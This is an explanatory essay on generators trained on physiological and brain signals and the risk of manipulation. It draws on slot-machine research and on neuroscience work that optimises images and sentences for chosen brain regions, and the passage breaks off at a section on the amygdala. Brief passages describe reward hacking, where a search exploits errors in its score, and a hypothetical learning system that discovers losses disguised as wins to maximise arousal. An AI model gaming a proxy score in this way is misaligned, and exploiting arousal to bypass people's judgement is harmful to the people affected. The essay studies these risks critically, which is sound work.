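# Generative systems trained on bodily reactions and the risk of manipulation

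## How a generator can be trained on bodily reactions

Generative systems are programs that produce new text, images, sound or video. Developers usually train them on large collections of existing material, then adjust them to produce outputs that people rate highly. Some researchers and companies now use other evidence of how people respond, such as palm sweat, pupil width, electrical activity at the scalp or how long someone keeps watching. The approach has medical and artistic uses. It also raises a worry about manipulation, because a system that keeps getting better at holding people's attention or stirring their emotions may come to produce material that works against their judgement, and may deliver it to millions at once.

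An experiment with virtual spiders shows how a program can be trained on bodily reactions. In *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2025) showed 22 people without a spider phobia an animated spider in virtual reality. A program could change six of the spider's features, such as its size, hairiness and closeness, which made 486 possible spiders. A sensor measured how well each person's skin conducted electricity, and software converted the reading into an anxiety level from 0 to 10. The experimenters set a target of 3 for a calm stretch and 7 for a tense one, and the program scored higher the closer the anxiety level came to the target. Using a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning, the program changed one feature at a time and learned over many rounds which changes raised its score for that person.

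The learning program beat the usual approach, a fixed rule that raises or lowers a randomly chosen feature depending on the gap from the target. In the tense stretches, the program's mean squared error was 6.82 and the rule's was 22.34, which means typical misses of very roughly 2.6 and 4.7 points on the ten-point scale. People also differed in which spiders frightened them most. These spiders fell into eight clusters, and a spider from one person's cluster tended to produce weaker reactions in everybody else.

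### The parts of the loop

The spider set-up has a generator, a signal from the person, an objective (the quantity the updates increase) and an update rule. An engineer can replace any one of these and keep the rest.

Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat because it applies some influence, senses the reaction through a microphone or camera, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg is arguing about what could happen and has no experiment to support the argument. The spider program did have a set point, as a thermostat does, since its score fell if the person became too anxious. An objective such as viewing time has no set point, so more always counts as better.

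Some closed loops have no objective. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that redraws the frames of old films according to a viewer's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The complexity of the EEG signal selects between two prompts and sets how heavily an image model alters each frame. The system doesn't score any brain state higher than another, so it has no state to push the viewer toward. Its makers did not test its effect on audiences.

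The signal need not come from a sensor. A model can predict what the sensor would have read, which saves wiring anybody up. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, write their objective as

u* = arg max sim(f(g(u)), y_target)

where u is an image, g(u) is the EEG that the image evokes, f extracts the features of interest, and sim measures how closely those features resemble a chosen target. The function g can be a person's actual brain or a neural network that imitates one, and Li and colleagues ran much of their search on the network. Failing both sensor and brain model, a developer can infer the reaction from behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. This is much the cheapest source, because ordinary apps log these things anyway.

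Update rules differ mainly in how long their effects last. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that changes only the prompt, so the generator is the same afterwards. A person looks at an image, and a decoder estimates from the EEG the probability that the person is satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the image is kept. Otherwise, a language model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes another image.

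Training alters the generator's internal weights, so the change affects everyone who uses the new version. In *EmoReward*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator this way. For each prompt, the generator made a group of clips, and automatic evaluators scored how well the faces, movements and general mood matched an intended emotion. The algorithm subtracted the group's mean μ from each clip's score R, divided the result by the group's standard deviation σ, and made clips with a high (R − μ)/σ more likely in future. The evaluators rated the emotion on screen and did not measure viewers' reactions, so a clip of a weeping man could score perfectly for sadness even if it bored viewers. But the same algorithm would work just as well with a score that predicted viewers' arousal.

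The generator's emotion accuracy also seemed to depend on the score used in training. Before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on held-out prompts was 0.655. Training on general video rewards alone lowered it to between 0.605 and 0.621, depending on the algorithm, and adding the emotion score brought it to between 0.632 and 0.674. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the drop is suggestive at best.

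Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding the brain itself to this kind of training. The quantity to increase would be the average of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref)

for a request x and an answer y. Here r is the usual reward, learned from preferences that people have stated. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. B is a signal from brain regions involved in valuation, either recorded or predicted, and α sets its weight. Donoso suggests that heart rate and skin conductance could supplement it. The paper is theoretical, and its aim is to align models better with human values. Whether B would serve that aim depends on what such signals measure.

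### What the signals measure

Psychologists commonly place emotions on two scales, arousal (the degree of bodily activation) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Most available sensors respond to arousal.

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands of the palm become active. *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (Wang, Baird and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a common index of the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, and heart rate as a common index of the parasympathetic system, which calms it. *Orienting and Emotional Perception* reports that skin conductance and pupil width increase more for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and most for the most arousing pictures. The heart slows down more when people look at emotional pictures, so a designer who assumed that excitement means a faster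 pulse would misread this response. In *Modulation of individual and synchronized activities of ankle plantarflexors during quiet standing*, an experiment on people standing still in different emotional states, high arousal raised skin conductance (p < 0.001), while pleasantness had no significant effect (p = 0.114).

In the spider experiment, the program hit its skin-conductance target more accurately than the fixed rule did, and people reported feeling tension, fear, discomfort and disgust. They found the fixed rule more pleasant and more boring.

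Researchers have tried to measure pleasure from the pupil since the 1960s, mostly without success. In *Emotional valence through pupil*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 50 grey pictures to 40 students and tried to classify each picture as positive or negative from the pupil alone. Accuracy was about 57%, close to guessing, even though all the pictures were equally bright. It reached 79% for pictures with low arousal and one particular level of visual detail, but only seven of the 50 pictures were low in arousal, so that figure is based on very few images. Light and mental effort also change the pupil, which makes pleasure even harder to measure outside a dark laboratory.

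*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse readings and trained models to classify both arousal and valence as high or low. Models trained on everyday recordings and tested on laboratory ones scored 0.79 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, so these signals do carry usable information. But in eight of the 19 datasets, the labels came from the task or stimulus, not from the person's own report. A model that labels a stress test "negative" may therefore have recognised the bodily effort of the test rather than an unpleasant feeling.

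EEG is fast and follows attention and evaluation more closely. But *Generative-augmented multimodal neuroaffective decoding for product evaluation* cautions that neither of the two EEG components most often used for this purpose is a unique sign of attractiveness. These are a difference in rhythm between the left and right front of the head and a slow wave that follows emotionally relevant pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder that reached 81% accuracy in ten people, but it learned from their button presses, and a press of "unsatisfied" could mean that the picture had the wrong number of objects.

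Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. According to *Fronto-striatal dysregulation in drug addiction and pathological gambling*, this signal is several steps removed from dopamine, the chemical messenger central to most theories of reward. Inferring a feeling from the location of brain activity, which researchers call reverse inference, is also difficult. A table of past experiments in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* unintentionally illustrates the problem. One experiment on curiosity treats activity in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, as desire for rewards. Another, on watching online videos, treats activity in the front part of the insula as negative or general arousal, and there it predicted less viewing. An optimiser that targets insula activity could therefore be selecting for either state.

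### Wanting, liking and exaggerated stimuli

Even an accurate measurement of activity in the brain's dopamine system would probably not measure pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The distinction goes back to experiments on rats. Researchers used a toxin to remove 98 to 99% of the dopamine from the animals' striatum, a region deep in the brain. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but when researchers ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they still made the normal facial expressions of enjoyment, such as licking their lips. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of liking it.

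There is also evidence from humans. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A log of their behaviour would have shown a clear preference for a dose they did not enjoy.

It is less certain how far this carries over to films or chatbots. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* holds that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the known exceptions often involve drugs, disease or some other interference with dopamine. On that view, long viewing is decent evidence of enjoyment for most people most of the time. It seems fair to expect an investigator to show a split between wanting and enjoyment for each product, by asking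 people what they enjoyed as well as logging what they did.

A search might end up somewhere strange because an exaggerated stimulus can provoke a stronger response than a natural one. Researchers in animal behaviour call this a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks, for example, beg for food by pecking at their parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that a thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. The chicks respond to a few features, such as redness, contrast and a narrow shape, and an object can have these to a greater degree than any gull does. Evolution had not selected against responding to the rod because gulls had never encountered one. Whether some videos affect people this way is an open question, and the gulls are only an analogy.

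### From ranking to generating

Someone had to make the red rod. Recommendation systems, which have shaped online media for two decades, can only choose among things that somebody has already made. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, a proposal for personalised video adverts, put the difference into two formulas. An advertiser who ranks a finished stock of N adverts solves

v = arg max U(v | u, p, c) over the pool {v₁, …, v_N}

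where U is the usefulness of advert v for a user u, a product p and a context c. An advertiser who generates solves the same problem over the space of all videos that a model could make. The best video in that space is at least as good, by the measure U, as the best in the pool, provided that the search can find it. Timing changes too. Under ranking, viewers' reactions inform the next round of production, weeks or months later. Xu and colleagues envisage adverts that change between one showing and the next, with a checking step meant to reject deceptive ones.

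Generating more clips raises the expected score of the best one. If a generator produces N clips whose scores follow a normal distribution, and the operator keeps the clip with the highest score, that clip scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.85 for N = 10,000.

The gain in the true reaction is smaller than this gain in the score. Suppose the score S and the true reaction T both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and correlate at r. Then T = rS + √(1 − r²)·E, where E is everything about the reaction that the score misses. E still averages zero when we pick a high S, so the expected gain in the true reaction is r times the gain in the score.

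| Clips (N) | Gain in score | True gain, r = 0.5 | True gain, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.39 |

With r = 0.5, the best of 10,000 clips should land near the 97th percentile of true reactions. With r = 0.1, it should land near the 65th, which a viewer might not notice. A more accurate score also helps far more than a larger search. An operator with r = 0.1 would need roughly a hundred trillion clips to match what r = 0.5 achieves with ten.

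Realistic values of r are scarce. Li and colleagues compared their predicted EEG with real recordings and found an average correlation of about 0.33, with a noise ceiling of at least 0.39. If a score tracked a viewer's reaction equally well, choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates would gain about 1.3 standard deviations. That assumption is generous, because their figure covers only the match between predicted and recorded brain signals, not the link from those signals to enjoyment or behaviour. Each further step weakens the correlation. For example, if a score correlates 0.5 with arousal and arousal correlates 0.2 with enjoyment, the score correlates only 0.1 with enjoyment, provided arousal is the only connection between them.

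The arithmetic can also overstate or understate the gains. It can overstate them because it assumes that r stays the same among extreme clips, whereas an intensive search tends to find clips whose scores are too high. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, and Zheng and colleagues designed their evaluators partly to limit it. The arithmetic can understate the gains because the table describes a single round of selection. Training repeats the round many times and shifts the average itself, so the gains can grow well beyond those in the table's last row.

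### Manipulation and how to test for it

A strong reaction does not prove wrongdoing. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it instead of giving reasons. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise while shaming the client's body.

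Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. In an influential definition, Daniel Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional and covert. Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the requirement that it be covert. The requirement of intention is harder to apply here, because a training algorithm has no intentions and its operators may never have looked at the clip it produced. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intention out of their definition. They count output as manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. That test seems more workable for a trained system.

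Entertainment also moves people without giving them reasons. A horror film is designed to raise the pulse, and its audience bought tickets for that. The film exploits a startle reflex, but not to extract a decision. It is different when arousal is used to get something from viewers that they would refuse on reflection, such as another hour or a purchase. Plenty of media falls between these two cases, such as an autoplaying series that people both enjoy and regret.

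El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process, which is the wrong of influencing a person by bypassing their judgement, from harm in the outcome, such as lost money or self-injury. Either can occur without the other. For example, sound reasons can lead someone to a bad result if an important fact is missing.

A claim that an optimised generator has injured people therefore needs separate evidence for each of four links: the system raised the signal it was optimised for, people's bodies reacted, their behaviour changed, and harm followed. A brain model's score can rise while no real brain responds, and people can sweat at a clip without changing their behaviour. The spider experiment supports the first two links well, but it did not follow participants' behaviour afterwards. It was also intended to cause fear, and it stopped automatically if a participant reached the maximum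 anxiety level.

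## Slot machines

Slot machines are the longest-studied example of a product built to excite people and keep them playing. They don't generate new content, and most adapt very little to the player. But gambling researchers have obtained the design documents for some machines, recorded players' bodily reactions and gathered decades of data on harm.

The industry tries to increase revenue, largely by getting people to play for longer. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reports that designers talk openly among themselves about raising "time-on-device" and "revenue per available customer".

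### How a spin works

When a player presses the button, the machine reads a value from a random number generator. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports that the generator runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly a thousand per second. The value determines where the reels will stop, so the spinning is only a display. Each spin is independent of the last, so a long losing run does not make a win more likely.

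Machines with physical reels add a step called virtual reel mapping. A physical reel usually has 22 stops, so three reels allow only 22³ = 10,648 combinations. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit, in which software draws the result from a longer, invisible reel and the physical reels only display it. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, gives an example with 64 virtual stops. The "Double 7" symbol takes up 2 of the 22 physical stops (9.1%) but only 2 of the 64 virtual ones (3.1%). If all three reels worked this way, a player who studied them would put the chance of three Double 7s at 1 in 1,331, but the actual chance would be 1 in 32,768. Telnaes wrote in the patent that such a machine is "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". The casino company that asked Nevada to approve virtual reels argued that they made large jackpots possible, but Harrigan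 lists several games with virtual reels and jackpots that an ordinary 22-stop machine could pay.

Virtual reels also let designers produce near misses, which are losses that look close to a win. On one 72-stop reel, designers placed five blanks on each side of the top symbol. Over 72 spins, the symbol lands on average once on the payline, the row that counts, and ten times just above or below it.

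Video slot machines can produce frequent near misses without virtual reels. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon obtained design documents for four games under Ontario's freedom-of-information law. One of the games was Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a video game with five animated reels. Its bonus round requires a lobster on each of the first three reels, which carry two, five and six lobsters respectively. Players therefore often see lobsters on the second and third reels but none on the first.

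Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays, a schedule psychologists call variable-ratio reinforcement. It produces fast, persistent responding in animals and people. *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* recounts the psychologist B. F. Skinner's remark in the 1950s that gambling proprietors had long known how well such schedules work. If each spin pays with probability p, a payout comes every 1/p spins on average. On Lobstermania, a person betting on one line gets something back about once in 20 spins, and a person betting on all 15 lines about once in three.

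The speed of play multiplies these effects. Harrigan and Dixon timed the games and found that a spin took about six seconds on the mechanical machines and three on the video ones, or half that if the player pressed a button to stop the reels early. At three seconds a spin, a player makes 1,200 spins an hour. With the maximum Lobstermania bet of $3.75, on a version that pays back 92.5% of wagers, the expected loss is 1,200 × $3.75 × 0.075, or about $338 an hour. Ontario also approved versions that pay back from 85% to 96.2%. They look the same to the player, but the 85% version keeps about four times as much per spin as the 96.2% version.

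### Losses disguised as wins

Suppose a player with $20.00 bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, for a total of $1.00, which leaves a balance of $19.00. Three matching symbols turn up on one line and pay 40 cents, so the balance rises to $19.40. The machine outlines the symbols, counts up the 40 cents and plays a chime, although the player has lost 60 cents. If the player had bet 5 cents on that line alone, the same symbols would have made a profit of 35 cents.

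In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of Lobstermania to see how often this happens.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

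With all 15 lines in play, more than half of the celebrations follow a loss.

Dixon and colleagues then tested how people's bodies react. They recruited students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year, gave each of them $200 to feed into a real Lobstermania machine, and told them to bet the maximum on every spin. They played about 138 spins each. In the 40 students with usable recordings, skin conductance rose about as much after disguised losses as after real wins. It rose significantly less after plain losses.

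Heart rate, by contrast, slowed most after real wins and showed no such extra slowing after disguised losses, so the two outcomes did not affect the body identically. Finding no significant difference in skin conductance among 40 people also doesn't show that the responses were equal. The students were gambling with the researchers' money, which probably made losing less unpleasant.

Players do seem to miscount their wins, though. Pacific Standard's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* describes a later experiment from Dixon's laboratory in which people won 28 times on average. They estimated 33 wins after playing without sound and 36 after playing with it, and most preferred the sound on. Designers knew about the effect, and one told Schüll that "positive reinforcement hides loss" (*Digital Gambling*, 2005).

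### Do near misses keep people playing?

The argument that near misses encourage gambling relies heavily on an experiment by Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. They built a game with two reels of six icons each. Either the player or the computer chose an icon on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. If it stopped on the chosen icon, which happened on one trial in six, the player won 50 pence. The icon stopped one place away on two trials in six and further away on the other three.

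Forty volunteers rated the outcomes. When they had chosen the icon themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than clear misses, but near misses made them keener to continue (p = 0.011). Wanting rose while liking fell, with no drug involved. Near misses did not motivate them in this way when the computer had chosen the icon. Clark and colleagues suggest that people take a near miss as a sign of growing skill, which it would be in target practice.

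Another 15 volunteers played in an fMRI scanner. Near misses produced more activity than clear misses in the lower part of the striatum and the front of the insula, and wins also activated both regions. Even so, the first group's ratings suggest that near misses didn't feel like wins. Neither experiment measured whether near misses made people play for longer.

Pisklak and colleagues tested whether near misses prolong play and did not find that they do. In their experiment, students paid 5 cents a click for a chance at 40 cents, and a win required three red circles, which appeared from left to right. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. In their place, 89 students saw near misses (red on the first two circles) and another 89 saw far misses (red on the last two), in which the first circle had already ruled out a win. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they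 kept playing (p = 0.148). Results from pigeons pecking for food were also inconclusive. In one version, eight birds averaged 613 further pecks with near misses and 784 with far misses. In another version, the averages were 678 and 573.

A third experiment makes these results harder to interpret. Pigeons learned that a light meant food, and they pecked at the light eagerly. But when the food stopped, showing them the light did not keep them working for longer. This kind of test may therefore not be sensitive enough to detect a reinforcing effect. That weakens the negative finding and the older positive findings from similar tests equally.

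The best known of these, by Kassinove and Schare, is the source of the claim that people persist most when 30% of spins are near misses. Their participants made an average of 10.3 further plays at that rate, compared with 5.9 at 15% and 6.7 at 45%. But individuals varied so widely that Pisklak and colleagues doubt the averages mean much. They also point out that in another much-cited experiment, a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next trial, whereas near misses on ordinary slot machines don't predict wins.

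In a preregistered 2020 experiment with scratch cards, Stange and Dixon found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but did not lead people to buy more cards. The entry *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as mixed. Even so, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the 30% claim as established.

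Near misses probably make people briefly want to keep playing but add little to how much they play. Problem gamblers may be different, and Pisklak has urged other researchers to test them, according to the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*.

### The machine zone and dark flow

Schüll made repeated research trips to Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, including an eighteen-month stay. She attended Gamblers Anonymous meetings, interned at a clinic for problem gamblers, and interviewed executives and game designers. One of the gamblers in *Addiction by Design* is Mollie, a hotel worker who spent whole paychecks in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. "I'm not playing to win," Mollie told Schüll. Mollie wanted to stay in what she called the machine zone, where nothing else mattered. Another gambler, Sharon, said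 it was better to spend two hours losing a jackpot than to stop and cash it out.

These accounts don't fit well with the usual explanation of the skin-conductance results. Dixon and colleagues follow earlier researchers in treating arousal as the main reward of gambling, but a Las Vegas psychologist who treated video gamblers told Schüll that they talked about numbness and escape, and hardly ever about excitement. Both could be right, because a player's palms may sweat briefly after each payout during hours of trance, and novices in a laboratory may respond differently from people who play every day.

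A designer at Silicon Gaming told Schüll that the company had worked hard on animated bonus rounds, then learned that the most committed players found them an interruption. The company shortened the animations. If it had tuned the game to produce the largest skin response, it might well have left them at full length.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo have tried to study the zone experimentally under the name dark flow. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a pleasurable but maladaptive state in which the game completely absorbs the player. In the study, 110 gamblers played a single-line and a multi-line simulator and reported more dark flow in the multi-line game. The games differ in several ways, including how often they pay and how many losses they disguise as wins, so the comparison can't show which feature was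 responsible. It is also unclear how pleasurable the state is for the worst affected. Mollie said that enjoyment was not one of the reasons for playing.

### How many people come to harm

*Addiction by Design* reports that 1 to 2% of the general population has pathological gambling, now called gambling disorder, at any given time. Another 3 to 4% have less severe problems. Some estimates put the two groups combined as high as 20% of regular gamblers. These figures are more than a decade old, and because they cover a single point in time, they don't show what share of new players will eventually develop the disorder. Its consequences include debt and divorce, and about 20% of people with the disorder attempt suicide.

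Problem gamblers also provide between 30 and 60% of total gambling revenue, according to studies. In Ontario, according to figures that Harrigan and Dixon cite, they provided about 60% of revenue from slot machines, compared with 22% from casino table games and 19% from lotteries, scratch cards and sports betting.

People already prone to the disorder may prefer machines, so none of this proves that the machines cause it. The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby, argued in 2010 that the problem lies in individuals, not products. The best evidence against that view in *Addiction by Design* is a series of studies, beginning in 2002, which found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This held even for people who had regularly gambled in other ways without trouble. The studies did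 not assign people to machines at random, so the comparison is not conclusive. But a fixed personal weakness can't easily explain why someone would gamble for years without harm and then become addicted within a year of switching to machines.

### What limits have achieved

Nevada's regulators banned one kind of near miss after hearings in 1988 and 1989. The manufacturer Universal had programmed its machines to determine first whether the player had lost, and then to select which loss to display, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. The regulators banned the second step and made Universal refit its machines. They did not ban clustering blanks around jackpot symbols, as Harrigan notes, so other manufacturers could keep producing near misses just above and below the payline.

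Some countries have considered slower machines. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* reports that Schüll considers the idea "wrongheaded", since people may just play longer with the same money. Doubling the time per spin halves the expected hourly loss, which helps someone who leaves at a set hour. But someone who plays until the money runs out loses the same amount and spends twice as long doing it.

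Changing the sounds looks more promising. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the cheerful sound after disguised losses with a negative one. Players tend to pause longer before the next spin after a win. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. The experiment took place in a laboratory and did not show that players would gamble less in a casino.

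### What carries over to generative systems

The comparison with slot machines is limited because gambling involves money. A payout can excite people because it is money, while a video clip or a chatbot's reply usually has no cash value. Slot machine losses are also recorded in dollars, whereas the harm of wasting an evening on a screen is hard to quantify. Still, Schüll's heaviest players treated money mainly as a way to keep playing. Rewards can also be unpredictable without being money, which is why critics so often compare video feeds to slot machines.

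A slot machine also has a fixed repertoire. Lobstermania has hundreds of millions of possible outcomes, but they all combine the same few symbols and sounds, and the player's reactions don't affect the draw. A generative system can make something new each time, based on the user's last reaction.

People designed slot machines by hand, with some early exceptions. Silicon Gaming's video poker dealt cards faster to people who played faster, and reset itself when play paused. Casinos also logged each player's bets, speed and visits. One entrepreneur was seeking a patent on lowering payouts whenever a shared jackpot had grown large enough to attract players anyway. But Schüll reported in 2005 that this technology could not yet adjust payouts to individual players.

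A learning system could have discovered disguised losses even if nobody at the casino had thought of them. Suppose a program chose the payouts on a $3.75 bet to get the largest skin response for the least money. Evidence from Dixon and colleagues suggests that returning $1.25 with a chime would produce about the same response as a real win. The casino would still keep $2.50, so the program would settle on disguised losses.

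## Images and sentences generated to drive chosen brain regions

Neuroscientists already use software to find pictures, sentences or videos that should raise or lower activity in a chosen region of the brain. They do this to learn what the region responds to, and nobody earns money from a stronger reaction. But these experiments also directly test whether content optimised for a brain signal has the predicted effect on real brains.

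### How the method works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers record brain activity while people look at many pictures. The Natural Scenes Dataset, which several of these projects share, contains fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions.
2. They fit an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a picture. An existing neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a simpler model learns how those numbers relate to the recorded activity.
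3. They search for pictures with a high predicted response, either by ranking existing ones or by adjusting the input to an image generator.
4. They show the winning pictures to people in a scanner, preferably people whose data did not train the model, and check whether activity changes as predicted.

Some projects stop after the third step, so their results are only predictions.

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, write the predicted response of a region R as

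m_R(q) = (1/|R|) Σ Φ(q)_v, summed over every voxel v in R

fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and |R| is the number of voxels in the region. The list of numbers q describes an image, and Φ is the encoding model, so m_R is the mean predicted response. The search starts from the q of an ordinary photograph and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises m_R. A generator then turns the final q into a picture.

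Researchers can also try to raise one region, i, while lowering another, j. The simplest objective is m_i − m_j, but a search could score well on that by changing one region a lot and the other hardly at all. Chen and colleagues therefore maximise

λ₁(m_i − m_j) − λ₂|m_i + m_j|

They set both weights to 0.5, which makes the expression equal to the smaller of m_i and −m_j. The score then improves only if the search raises the smaller value. They tried this on the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Raising activity in the face area while lowering it in the place area produced faces against plain backgrounds, and raising it in both produced faces among buildings.

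Chen and colleagues scored the finished pictures with a second encoding model, built on a different image network and not used in the search. This was to guard against reward hacking, in which a search exploits errors in its score. The second model catches some errors, but it learned from the same eight people's recordings as the first and could share its mistakes. MindPilot, which runs a similar search on predicted EEG, has the same problem.

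### Single neurons in monkeys

In two experiments published in 2019, generated images activated visual neurons in monkeys more strongly than the natural images tested. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area, in three macaques. They built a model of each recording site and used it to synthesise new patterns. They designed some patterns to excite one site as much as possible, and these produced more activity than hundreds of naturalistic images did. They designed others to excite one site while keeping the others quiet, and these also came closer to that goal than the naturalistic images did. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, which reuses their data, describes the comparison set as 640 grey images of objects such as cars, faces and fruit, each placed on a random natural background.

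In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used live recordings instead of an encoding model to guide the search. They recorded from six macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Each run began with 40 random textures. A program kept the ten images that had produced the most firing, made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes behind the successful images, and repeated the process for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

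Responses to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 runs, almost always increasing. In 25 runs, the strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and in 24 of these the response to the evolved image was stronger. Some of the evolved images looked like animals or familiar people, while others had no obvious subject. At one site, natural photographs produced slightly stronger responses than the evolved images. These photographs showed an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown, and the image that evolved there looked a little like this person.

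These are the clearest cases of supernormal stimulation in this line of work, although they involve neurons firing rather than a change in behaviour like that of the gull chicks. The comparison also depends on how many natural images the researchers tried. An evolved image might make a neuron fire more than any of a few hundred or even a few thousand photographs, but less than a photograph nobody tested.

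An optimised image can look natural. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes using subtle changes to natural scenes to shift activity in the inferior temporal cortex toward a pattern the experimenter chose. The goal was to change the chosen pattern without affecting the rest of the response to the scene.

### Sentences for the language network

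*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to people and text. The language network is a group of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that we use to understand and produce language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers used GPT2-XL, an early large language model, to turn each sentence into numbers, and fitted an encoding model to predict the network's response from those numbers. On new sentences, its predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.38, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.56 given the noise in the recordings.

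They then scored about 1.8 million sentences from existing collections of text, and tested the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress") on new participants. In a smaller experiment, they had a program rewrite random sentences instead of choosing existing ones.

| Test | New participants | Drive, against ordinary sentences | Suppress, against ordinary sentences |
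|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentences, mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Chosen sentences, grouped by type | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Rewritten sentences, mixed together | 2 | 57% higher | No reduction |

The chosen sentences had an effect in the same direction in both tests, but its size was 85.7% in one and 12.9% in the other, so quoting only the larger figure would be misleading. The rewritten sentences often resembled lists of words, which the encoding model was not trained on, and Tuckute and colleagues think this is why suppression failed.

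The results also show that a strong brain response may have little to do with enjoyment. One of the drive sentences was "Turin loves me not, nor will," while one of the suppress sentences was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues had 3,600 people rate the sentences, and found that the network responded most to those that were surprising and somewhat odd but still resembled normal language. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences, ratings of how exciting the content was barely correlated with the response (r = −0.03), and more positive sentences produced slightly weaker responses (r = −0.15). A chatbot trained to maximise activity in this network would probably write awkward prose that few people wanted to read.

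### NeuroVolve and the amygdala

The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, is a more troubling target because it is important in emotion and motivation, and researchers have linked it to anxiety and depression. Chen and colleagues tested whether generated pictures could raise or lower its activity in people who had contributed no data to the encoding models.

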